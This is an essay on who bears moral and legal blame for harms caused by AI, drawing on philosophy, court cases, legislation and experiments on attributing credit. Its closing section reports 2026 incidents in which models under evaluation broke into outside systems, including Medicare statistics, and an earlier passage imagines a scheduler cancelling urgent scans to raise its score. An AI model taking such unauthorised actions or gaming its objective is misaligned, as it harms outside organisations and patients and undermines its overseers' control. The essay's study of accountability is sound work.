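Tigard (2020) denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt or cut back AI systems because of the gap and with optimists who hope to bridge it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) likewise concludes that autonomous AI causes no gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025) ask in the subtitle of *Responsibility gaps and technology* whether the problem is old wine in new bottles. It may well be, because when a large organisation hurts somebody through a hundred small decisions, we can have the same trouble finding a culprit without any AI.

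Some people accept that the gap exists but don't want to close it. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman surveys replies, including the view that gaps exist but need not worry us much. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome.

Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He means people who are *answerable*, whether or not they are to blame. On his account, you are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an explanation, and perhaps an apology.

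To support this, Kiener borrows John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear because you failed to act on it. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. Similarly, the driver can't undo the accident, but answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. The engineers who wrote the driving software, its testers, the people who checked that it met the regulations, the designers of its warnings and its user all played a part. Each is answerable if they caused the accident and had an obligation to guard against it.

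This doesn't fill Matthias's gap, because Kiener allows people to escape blame by showing that they took proper care. But it does answer the excuse argument in another way. Unlike a landslide, the makers can explain what they did. The hospital's patient can reasonably ask them what they tested and why they chose that score, and they would wrong her by replying that these things happen.

Punishment needs a stricter standard than blame. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they probably won't have the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment. Makers won't deserve it either, unless they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. So people will want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it. He thinks compensating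 victims is easier, for example through insurance.

If the makers of the hospital system saw urgent scans disappear in tests and sold the system anyway, they were reckless, and Danaher's standard would allow us to punish them. If they never thought to check, we can still blame them and expect them to put things right, but they may not deserve punishment. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when the makers are to blame.

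The analogy does give makers one fair complaint. As The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explains, Danaher worries that people who get no satisfaction from punishing a robot will scapegoat its programmers instead. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the demand for punishment by casting doubt on the intuitions that produce it.

### Parents, breeders and people who evolve robots

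Even if the makers of AI are not much like nature, they may be like other people who shape a creature they don't fully control. Balogh discusses an example from John Sullins, in which we praise both a guide dog and its trainer for the dog's good work. Balogh agrees that the dog can share responsibility but denies that a robot can, because a dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it. Her evidence is that dogs of one breed behave alike in very different homes, while different breeds behave differently.

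But people created those breeds. The differences between them are good evidence that training isn't the only influence on a dog's character, but breeding is a human influence too. So a breeder who breeds dogs for aggression and sells them to families with small children is to blame when one of the dogs bites a child, even though she couldn't have predicted which dog or which child it would be.

People who evolve physical robots would have even less direct control. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider machines that could reproduce with random changes, using 3D printers and automatic assembly. They call this second-order engineering, because people build a system that builds the robots. Selection would favour whatever worked, so robots might pull down houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber.

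They suggest allowing robots to reproduce only in a central facility, where people could test each new robot before releasing it and could shut the process down. People could also record every robot's ancestry and inspect its inherited plan before building it, which dog breeders can do only in part. But they admit that nobody yet understands how such a process would unfold, and that it is unclear how far its designers would be responsible for the results several generations later.

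Eiben and colleagues still insist that somebody must take responsibility, partly because otherwise nobody can keep control of the process. They mean that people should decide in advance who will watch the robots and who will stop them. A person who accepts one of these jobs and neglects it may be to blame if a robot that nobody foresaw does harm.

| Who does the shaping | Knowledge | Control | Purpose |
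|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None | None, since it makes no choices | None |
| Parents | Know the child well, but only from outside | Set the rules at home, with less influence every year | Usually want the child to do well and become independent |
| Teachers | Know their subject and something of each pupil | Choose lessons and marks for a few hours a week | Want pupils to learn particular things |
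| Dog breeders | Know the parents' temperaments and pedigrees | Choose which dogs mate | Want particular traits |
| People who evolve robots | Can record every robot's ancestry, but can't predict later generations well | Set the conditions for selection and can shut it down | Want robots that do a job |
| Makers of a trained AI system | Can't read most of what it has learned, but can test it | Choose its objective and much of its data, and can retrain or withdraw it | Want a product that does a task |

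Only natural selection has no knowledge, control or purpose. The others in the comparison have enough knowledge and control to be careless, and a good purpose doesn't excuse carelessness. Parents who love their toddler, for example, are still to blame if they leave him alone with matches.

Parents are usually not to blame if their son burns down a barn at forty. This is the most promising comparison for AI makers who want an excuse, because the parents are excused even though they once had a great deal of influence over him. But we excuse them partly because he is now an adult who understands what fire does and can answer for himself. Someone who says that a hospital's AI system can't be responsible for anything can't also excuse its makers on those grounds. The makers' position would be closer to that of a toddler's parents.

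### Putting all the blame on the makers

The makers-only argument is the other extreme, that all the blame belongs to the makers. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the editors introduce Jan Wasserziehr, a philosopher of technology, with a practical reason to accept that conclusion. They write that AI is a tool built by people whose interests are often corporate, and that the more we treat it as human, the more easily those people can avoid responsibility. Wasserziehr objects to much of the ordinary vocabulary for AI, including "hallucinating" chatbots and even "machine learning". As far as he knows, we have no tradition of calling industrial machines "strong", though they lift far more than we can.

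Balogh has a similar fear. For example, someone might hijack their spouse's self-driving car to kill the spouse for the insurance money, and then blame the car.

These are good reasons to be suspicious when a company says that its AI did something. They don't show that an AI system could never be responsible, because a belief can be convenient for a company and still be true. They also don't show that the makers deserve all the blame, even if software can never deserve any, because other people are involved. In Balogh's example, most of the blame belongs to the murderous spouse. In the hospital case, some may belong to a manager who bought the system without asking how it treated urgent patients, or who left nobody to check what it had cancelled.

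Tracing responsibility back to the makers and no further also raises a problem. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that as we learn how people's surroundings shape what they do, credit and blame pass from the people to the surroundings. He noticed that we already praise people less when we can easily see what made them act well. For example, a child who shares her sweets unprompted gets more credit than one whose mother is standing over her.

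If we can trace the cancelled scans back to the makers' choices, we can trace those choices back further in the same way. The makers had investors who wanted quick results, teachers who never mentioned hospital patients and a customer who cared about waiting lists. Outside influences shaped each of those people too. If conduct that comes from such influences never deserves blame, then nobody deserves blame, including the makers, and we would be left blaming conditions that can't be held responsible for anything.

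This would not have troubled Skinner, who wanted to change people's surroundings instead of blaming them. On his view, fining AI companies might still make sense if it made them test their systems better. But such a fine would train the companies without implying that they deserved it, so Skinner's view can't support the makers-only argument, which says that somebody deserves the blame. Anyone who wants to keep the idea of blame has to stop tracing it back somewhere along the chain of causes. People who can understand reasons and act on them are a natural place to stop, and the makers are such people whatever the software turns out to be.

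### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Wasserziehr's worry is strongest if there is a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming the machine leaves less for its makers. Dennett's essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which MIT Press excerpted in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, suggests that blame doesn't work this way. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL, the ship's computer, kills four of the astronauts.

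Dennett starts with credit, which he thinks Deep Blue deserves for winning the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov. Its designers didn't find the winning moves, and one of them would never have dared to capture a pawn while under attack, as the program did. We can congratulate the designers on building Deep Blue, just as we can congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents on him. Kasparov went on to win the match, and he deserves the credit for that however hard his teachers worked. Nobody thinks he deserves less because he had more teachers.

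This credit is only for playing chess. Dennett doesn't think Deep Blue could be morally responsible, because it can't form beliefs about its own beliefs or criticise its own aims. HAL appears to have these abilities, so Dennett considers what excuses he might have, including brainwashing. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel, says that people *trained* HAL for his mission, and Dennett asks when training stops making someone more responsible and starts making them less so. He says this depends on whether they can still think for themselves and change their minds when they hear good reasons.

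Another excuse is ignorance. The crew planned to disconnect HAL, and he may not have known that they could reconnect him later. Dennett says that this ignorance might be excusable, and that we might blame HAL's trainers for not telling him. The same fact can count in HAL's favour and against his trainers without any blame moving from him to them, although it seems to move here. HAL's excuse would be that he didn't know, and it would be just as good if his trainers had told him and a loose wire had wiped the memory. We could still blame his trainers for not telling him even if he had found out for himself and killed the crew anyway.

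One person's blame can change without anyone else's changing. People probably think of blame as a fixed sum because compensation often is one. If a cancelled scan costs a patient £100,000 and the hospital pays her in full, the software company needn't pay her again. But a burglar who brings a lookout is no less guilty than if he had come alone. Similarly, Phillips and Shaw's hungry workers could be less to blame without the government being more to blame.

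A more modest version of Wasserziehr's worry could still be right. Investigators have limited time, newspapers have limited space, and a company may prefer stories about a rogue machine to stories about a rushed product. That would be a reason to watch how companies use talk of responsible machines, but it wouldn't mean that the machine's guilt had reduced theirs.

If nobody tested the hospital's system on urgent cases, its makers are to blame for that, and the manager may be to blame for leaving it unsupervised. The system probably deserves no blame, because it doesn't understand what a scan is for. If it did understand, and cancelled the scans anyway to improve its score, it would be to blame too, but the makers would still have failed to test it.

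## How law and ordinary judgement assign blame for AI behaviour

If the patient sued, the court would look at what the makers and the hospital did, and at what she lost. It wouldn't have to decide whether the booking system understands what a scan is for. The companies might still argue that the machine acted by itself. A Canadian tribunal, the California legislature and the European Union have each dealt with that argument differently.

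### A chatbot's advice about fares

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to book a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied within a week, but later learned that the airline doesn't give the discount after travel, a policy stated on a page the chatbot had linked to.

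Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. As the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains, someone who claims for negligent misrepresentation has to show five things:

- the company owed them a duty of care;
- what it told them was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it was negligent in telling them so;
- they reasonably relied on it;
- they lost something as a result.

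Moffatt proved all five and won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

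The airline's argument would have been bad even if the chatbot had been a person. A human clerk is also an agent of the airline, and employers ordinarily have to pay when their staff carelessly mislead a customer. So Air Canada would still have lost even if it had persuaded Rivers that training had formed its chatbot just as nature and upbringing form a clerk.

The comparison played no part in the case. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody established whether it was a trained network or a list of prepared answers. Rivers thought even the difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page was irrelevant.

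Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It didn't explain why it shouldn't be liable for its representatives, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Better preparation might have strengthened its argument about the contract, but probably not its argument about the chatbot.

### California's barred defence

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the law added, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves against a claim that it caused harm by saying that it did so "autonomously". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the law, quotes her on cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming or killing themselves.

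The law doesn't give anyone a new right to sue, so claimants still have to prove whatever California already required. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill (2025), people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In California, the hospital's patient might therefore have to show that the makers failed to take ordinary care, perhaps by never testing the system on urgent scans, and that this harmed her.

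Defendants also keep most of their arguments. They can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was at fault. The makers couldn't use the fact that the system cancelled the scan by itself as a defence, but they could argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellations, which was Matthias's reason for excusing makers, and that the hospital left nobody to check on the system. They would need evidence for these arguments, and a court could ask what tests they ran and what those tests showed.

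The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and says that some AI developers had tried to use the defence. It connects the law with a 1979 remark from IBM that a computer cannot be held accountable, and reasons that accountability therefore shifts to those who built, modified or deployed the system. This is close to the makers-only argument, but it includes users. The law doesn't depend on that reasoning, since a company could be liable even if its AI system were a responsible agent. "Autonomously" here seems to mean only that the system ran without an operator, so the legislature could pass the law without deciding whether a machine can have values of its own.

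A defendant could argue that an AI system acts for itself, just as people do even though nature formed them. California's statute doesn't mention nature or brains, but it would still forbid this argument.

### Products that go on learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, basing liability on the defect rather than on anyone's conduct. It counts software as a product unless it is free, open-source and non-commercial. Following a correction in May 2026, it applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

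A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Only some kinds of damage count: death, injury, harm to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of private data. The hospital's patient could claim for an injury, but Moffatt couldn't have claimed for an overpriced ticket.

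Proving a defect could be very difficult when nobody can read a network's weights. Under the directive, if the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the makers to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if they don't. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is *likely*. The court must then presume it unless the makers can rebut the presumption. The directive's explanatory recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, give machine learning as an example of such complexity. They add that the claimant needn't explain how the AI system's characteristics make her case harder to prove. Matthias thought the obscurity of neural networks helped to excuse their makers, but here it helps the patient.

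The directive also covers his other worry, machines that keep learning after they are sold. Suppose a lift learns to close its doors sooner at busy times and breaks somebody's arm. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't if the defect is due to software it still controls, and being able to send out updates counts as control. According to the recitals, such software includes machine-learning algorithms, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

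Matthias objected to blaming manufacturers for this kind of harm, but the recitals describe liability "irrespective of fault" as a way of sharing risk fairly. The lift's manufacturer can spread the cost of a few broken arms over the price of every lift, which the injured person can't do.

The manufacturer has one defence that resembles the plea of unpredictability. It isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Izquierdo Grau's *Development risks defence in the digital age* calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. It wouldn't help the makers of the hospital's system much, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what these makers knew. A trial run with a few urgent patients would probably have revealed the missing appointments. The defence is more likely to help the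 maker of a language model that misbehaves only in a very rare situation. But national governments can restrict it for specific kinds of product if they show that the public interest requires it.

Under the directive, the makers have to pay the patient in full even if the hospital's manager was careless too, though they can try to recover some of the money from others. Only the patient's own fault, or that of somebody she is responsible for, can reduce what the makers owe.

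The comparison with nature plays no part in this. The directive doesn't require anyone to settle whether makers who put an unsafe product on the market designed its harmful behaviour, which was the hard question about a model's unintended flattery.

### Brains in the law journals

The comparison with brains did matter in an Australian patent case. Stephen Thaler applied for a patent naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, and the patent office refused it. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that a machine could be an inventor.

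According to the legal scholar Tomas Fitzgerald, writing in The Conversation, the judge reasoned that "inventor" describes a function, as "dishwasher" does, so it can refer to a person or a thing. The judge also drew an analogy with human neurons and concluded from it that the system could be considered autonomous. If Fitzgerald is right, the brain comparison helped an AI system get credit for an invention, though the judge didn't let it own the patent. Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia overturned the ruling in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022).

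That case was about credit, but a defendant could use the same analogy to blame a machine. The analogy is weak for both purposes. A network that reads handwritten digits also has units loosely modelled on neurons, and nobody would call it autonomous in the philosophical sense or give it credit for its work. To meet Bartha's standard, someone using the analogy would have to explain how the resemblance between units and neurons makes a system the author of what it does.

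To find out how common such reasoning was among lawyers, Fitzgerald looked up every use of "neural network" in a set of Australian law journals from 2015 to 2021. He found nearly 50 papers, most of which tried to explain the term. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and the overwhelming majority of those made a direct analogy, suggesting that AI systems replicate how minds or brains work. Only three papers discussed the mathematics beyond a broad reference to statistics, two used pictures or diagrams, and none used formulas or computer code.

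Fitzgerald traces the habit to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a very simple model of neurons. The model described real neurons poorly but proved useful for designing logic circuits, and computer scientists kept the name. He compares this to physicists who assume, for convenience, that a cow is a sphere. If that assumption later helped people design ball pits, that would not show that ball pits have something to do with dairy farming.

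Fitzgerald's numbers come from one country's journals and stop before ChatGPT. They also measure how legal scholars explain neural networks, which may not affect what those scholars conclude about liability. Still, other people who write for the public share his concern. Browne, in *Neurological Metaphor in Deep Learning*, argues that the metaphor overstates the likeness to the brain and hides other ways of understanding the technology. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?* describes deep learning as only "loosely based" on the brain's architecture, which is more careful than most of the papers Fitzgerald studied seem to have been.

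### A tool or an artist

Outside court, people often decide whom to blame based on how someone tells the story. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* They began with *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500 after estimating its value at $10,000. Christie's announced that an artificial intelligence had created it. The Paris collective Obvious had chosen the image, printed it and put it up for sale, and it kept the money. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had written code that Obvious apparently reused with few changes, got nothing.

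In the first study, people read about how a program makes pictures of this kind and rated how responsible each party involved was for the result. In one version the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in the other it broke copyright law and led to a fine. People who saw the program as more humanlike than average rated its responsibility at 4.75, compared with 3.03 for everyone else. The link between seeing the program as humanlike and holding it responsible was stronger when the picture led to a fine.

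They also gave higher ratings to the person who wrote the learning algorithm and to the people whose work the program had learned from, and they didn't rate the artist lower. So the more humanlike they found the program, the more responsibility they assigned in total, rather than dividing up a fixed amount.

The second study tested whether wording could produce such differences. Some people read about a tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself. They rated everyone's responsibility, then divided a fine or an award of $400,000 among the humans. Judging from the published statistics, about 127 people took part in the first study and about 320 in the second. The table gives the approximate effect, in standard deviations, of describing the program as an agent, calculated from these numbers and assuming groups of equal size.

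| Who or what | Change in responsibility | Change in share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Up by 0.29 | Not included |
| The artist, who trained and used the program | Down by 0.38 | Down by 0.60 |
| The technologist, who wrote the learning algorithm | Up by 0.35 | Up by 0.49 |
| The curator, who chose the picture and took it to auction | No clear change | No clear change |
| The crowd, whose work supplied the examples | No clear change | No clear change |

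Most of these effects are modest, about midway between the two that Phillips and Shaw found when they told people of a government's plan. Their direction is more surprising. Wasserziehr feared that humanlike descriptions help the people behind AI avoid responsibility, but here they reduced the artist's responsibility and increased the technologist's. The makers of the hospital's system are probably more like the artist, since they used a known method to train a particular system. If so, a headline about a rogue scheduler would reduce the blame they receive, and some of it would shift to whoever invented the method.

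This is weak evidence about blame in hospitals, because the participants were online workers judging pictures, and most people have no settled views about who should be held responsible for a bad portrait. Epstein and colleagues also point out that the two stories differed both in what the program did and in how humanlike the language was, so either difference could explain the results. They add that they measured what people think, not who should be accountable.

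They also discuss research on other ways blame can move. Gill found that people considered it more acceptable for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to do so, because they held the car responsible. Elish describes a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a failure takes the anger for it. For example, a passenger whose flight has been cancelled shouts at the employee at the desk, who had nothing to do with it. In the hospital, the receptionist would be in that position.

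None of these studies tested whether it matters that a machine's origins resemble a person's. The experiments that compared planned causes with natural ones came closer, but their wrongdoers were human.

### The intrusions of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company says the model was searching for answers and saw no personal health records. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing its training incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American technology firm. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered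 questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

The model itself could be blamed. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes an agent that went "rogue" and "infiltrated" the portal, which resembles the description Epstein's second group read of an artist that acted for itself. Kwon talked about the model more as a tool, saying in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that AI agents can be "used in an accidental way" to do things that nobody intended. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents, which it usually calls "misalignment". The term means that a system did something its users didn't intend, regardless of who was at fault.

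The companies' test setups were another candidate for blame. OpenAI has since added precautions to its training environments, including an alarm that goes off when a model interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations, during misconfigured evaluations. Blaming a bad configuration still means blaming people, because someone at a company has to configure or approve the test.

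Kwon accepted that the company was at fault. He told the committee that the breach "should not have happened" and that OpenAI was sorry. Much of his apology was for how long the company had taken to tell anyone. He said people at OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and had treated the breach as a technical matter to take up with technical staff. Whatever responsibility the model had for the intrusion, the model had nothing to do with the late email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, is also about who knew what, and when.

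He also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible advice, but it would be a poor excuse, like Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on another page.

The comparison with nature played no part in Kwon's reported answers. It would have been out of place, because OpenAI was explaining itself, apologising, and spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, none of which nature can do. Kiener would say that a company owes people at least an explanation, whether or not it was to blame for the first breach.

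It would be harder for OpenAI to claim that later breaches took it by surprise. Kwon said real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on the Medicare case, but it also means an agent got into somebody else's system after OpenAI knew its agents did this.

At the time of the hearing, the Australian government had set up a task force and was considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. Laws against unauthorised access usually require somebody to have intended it or known about it, and OpenAI says the breach was an accident. If that is true, there may be no one to convict, which is roughly the situation Danaher predicted.

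If an Australian agency brought a civil claim against OpenAI in California, and California law applied, AB 316 would stop the company from arguing in its defence that its agent acted autonomously. The agency would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless and that it had suffered harm, which might be difficult if nobody took anything sensitive. The new European rules wouldn't help even an agency in Europe, because they compensate only individual people. They also let a company escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which might well be true of a model that was still being tested.
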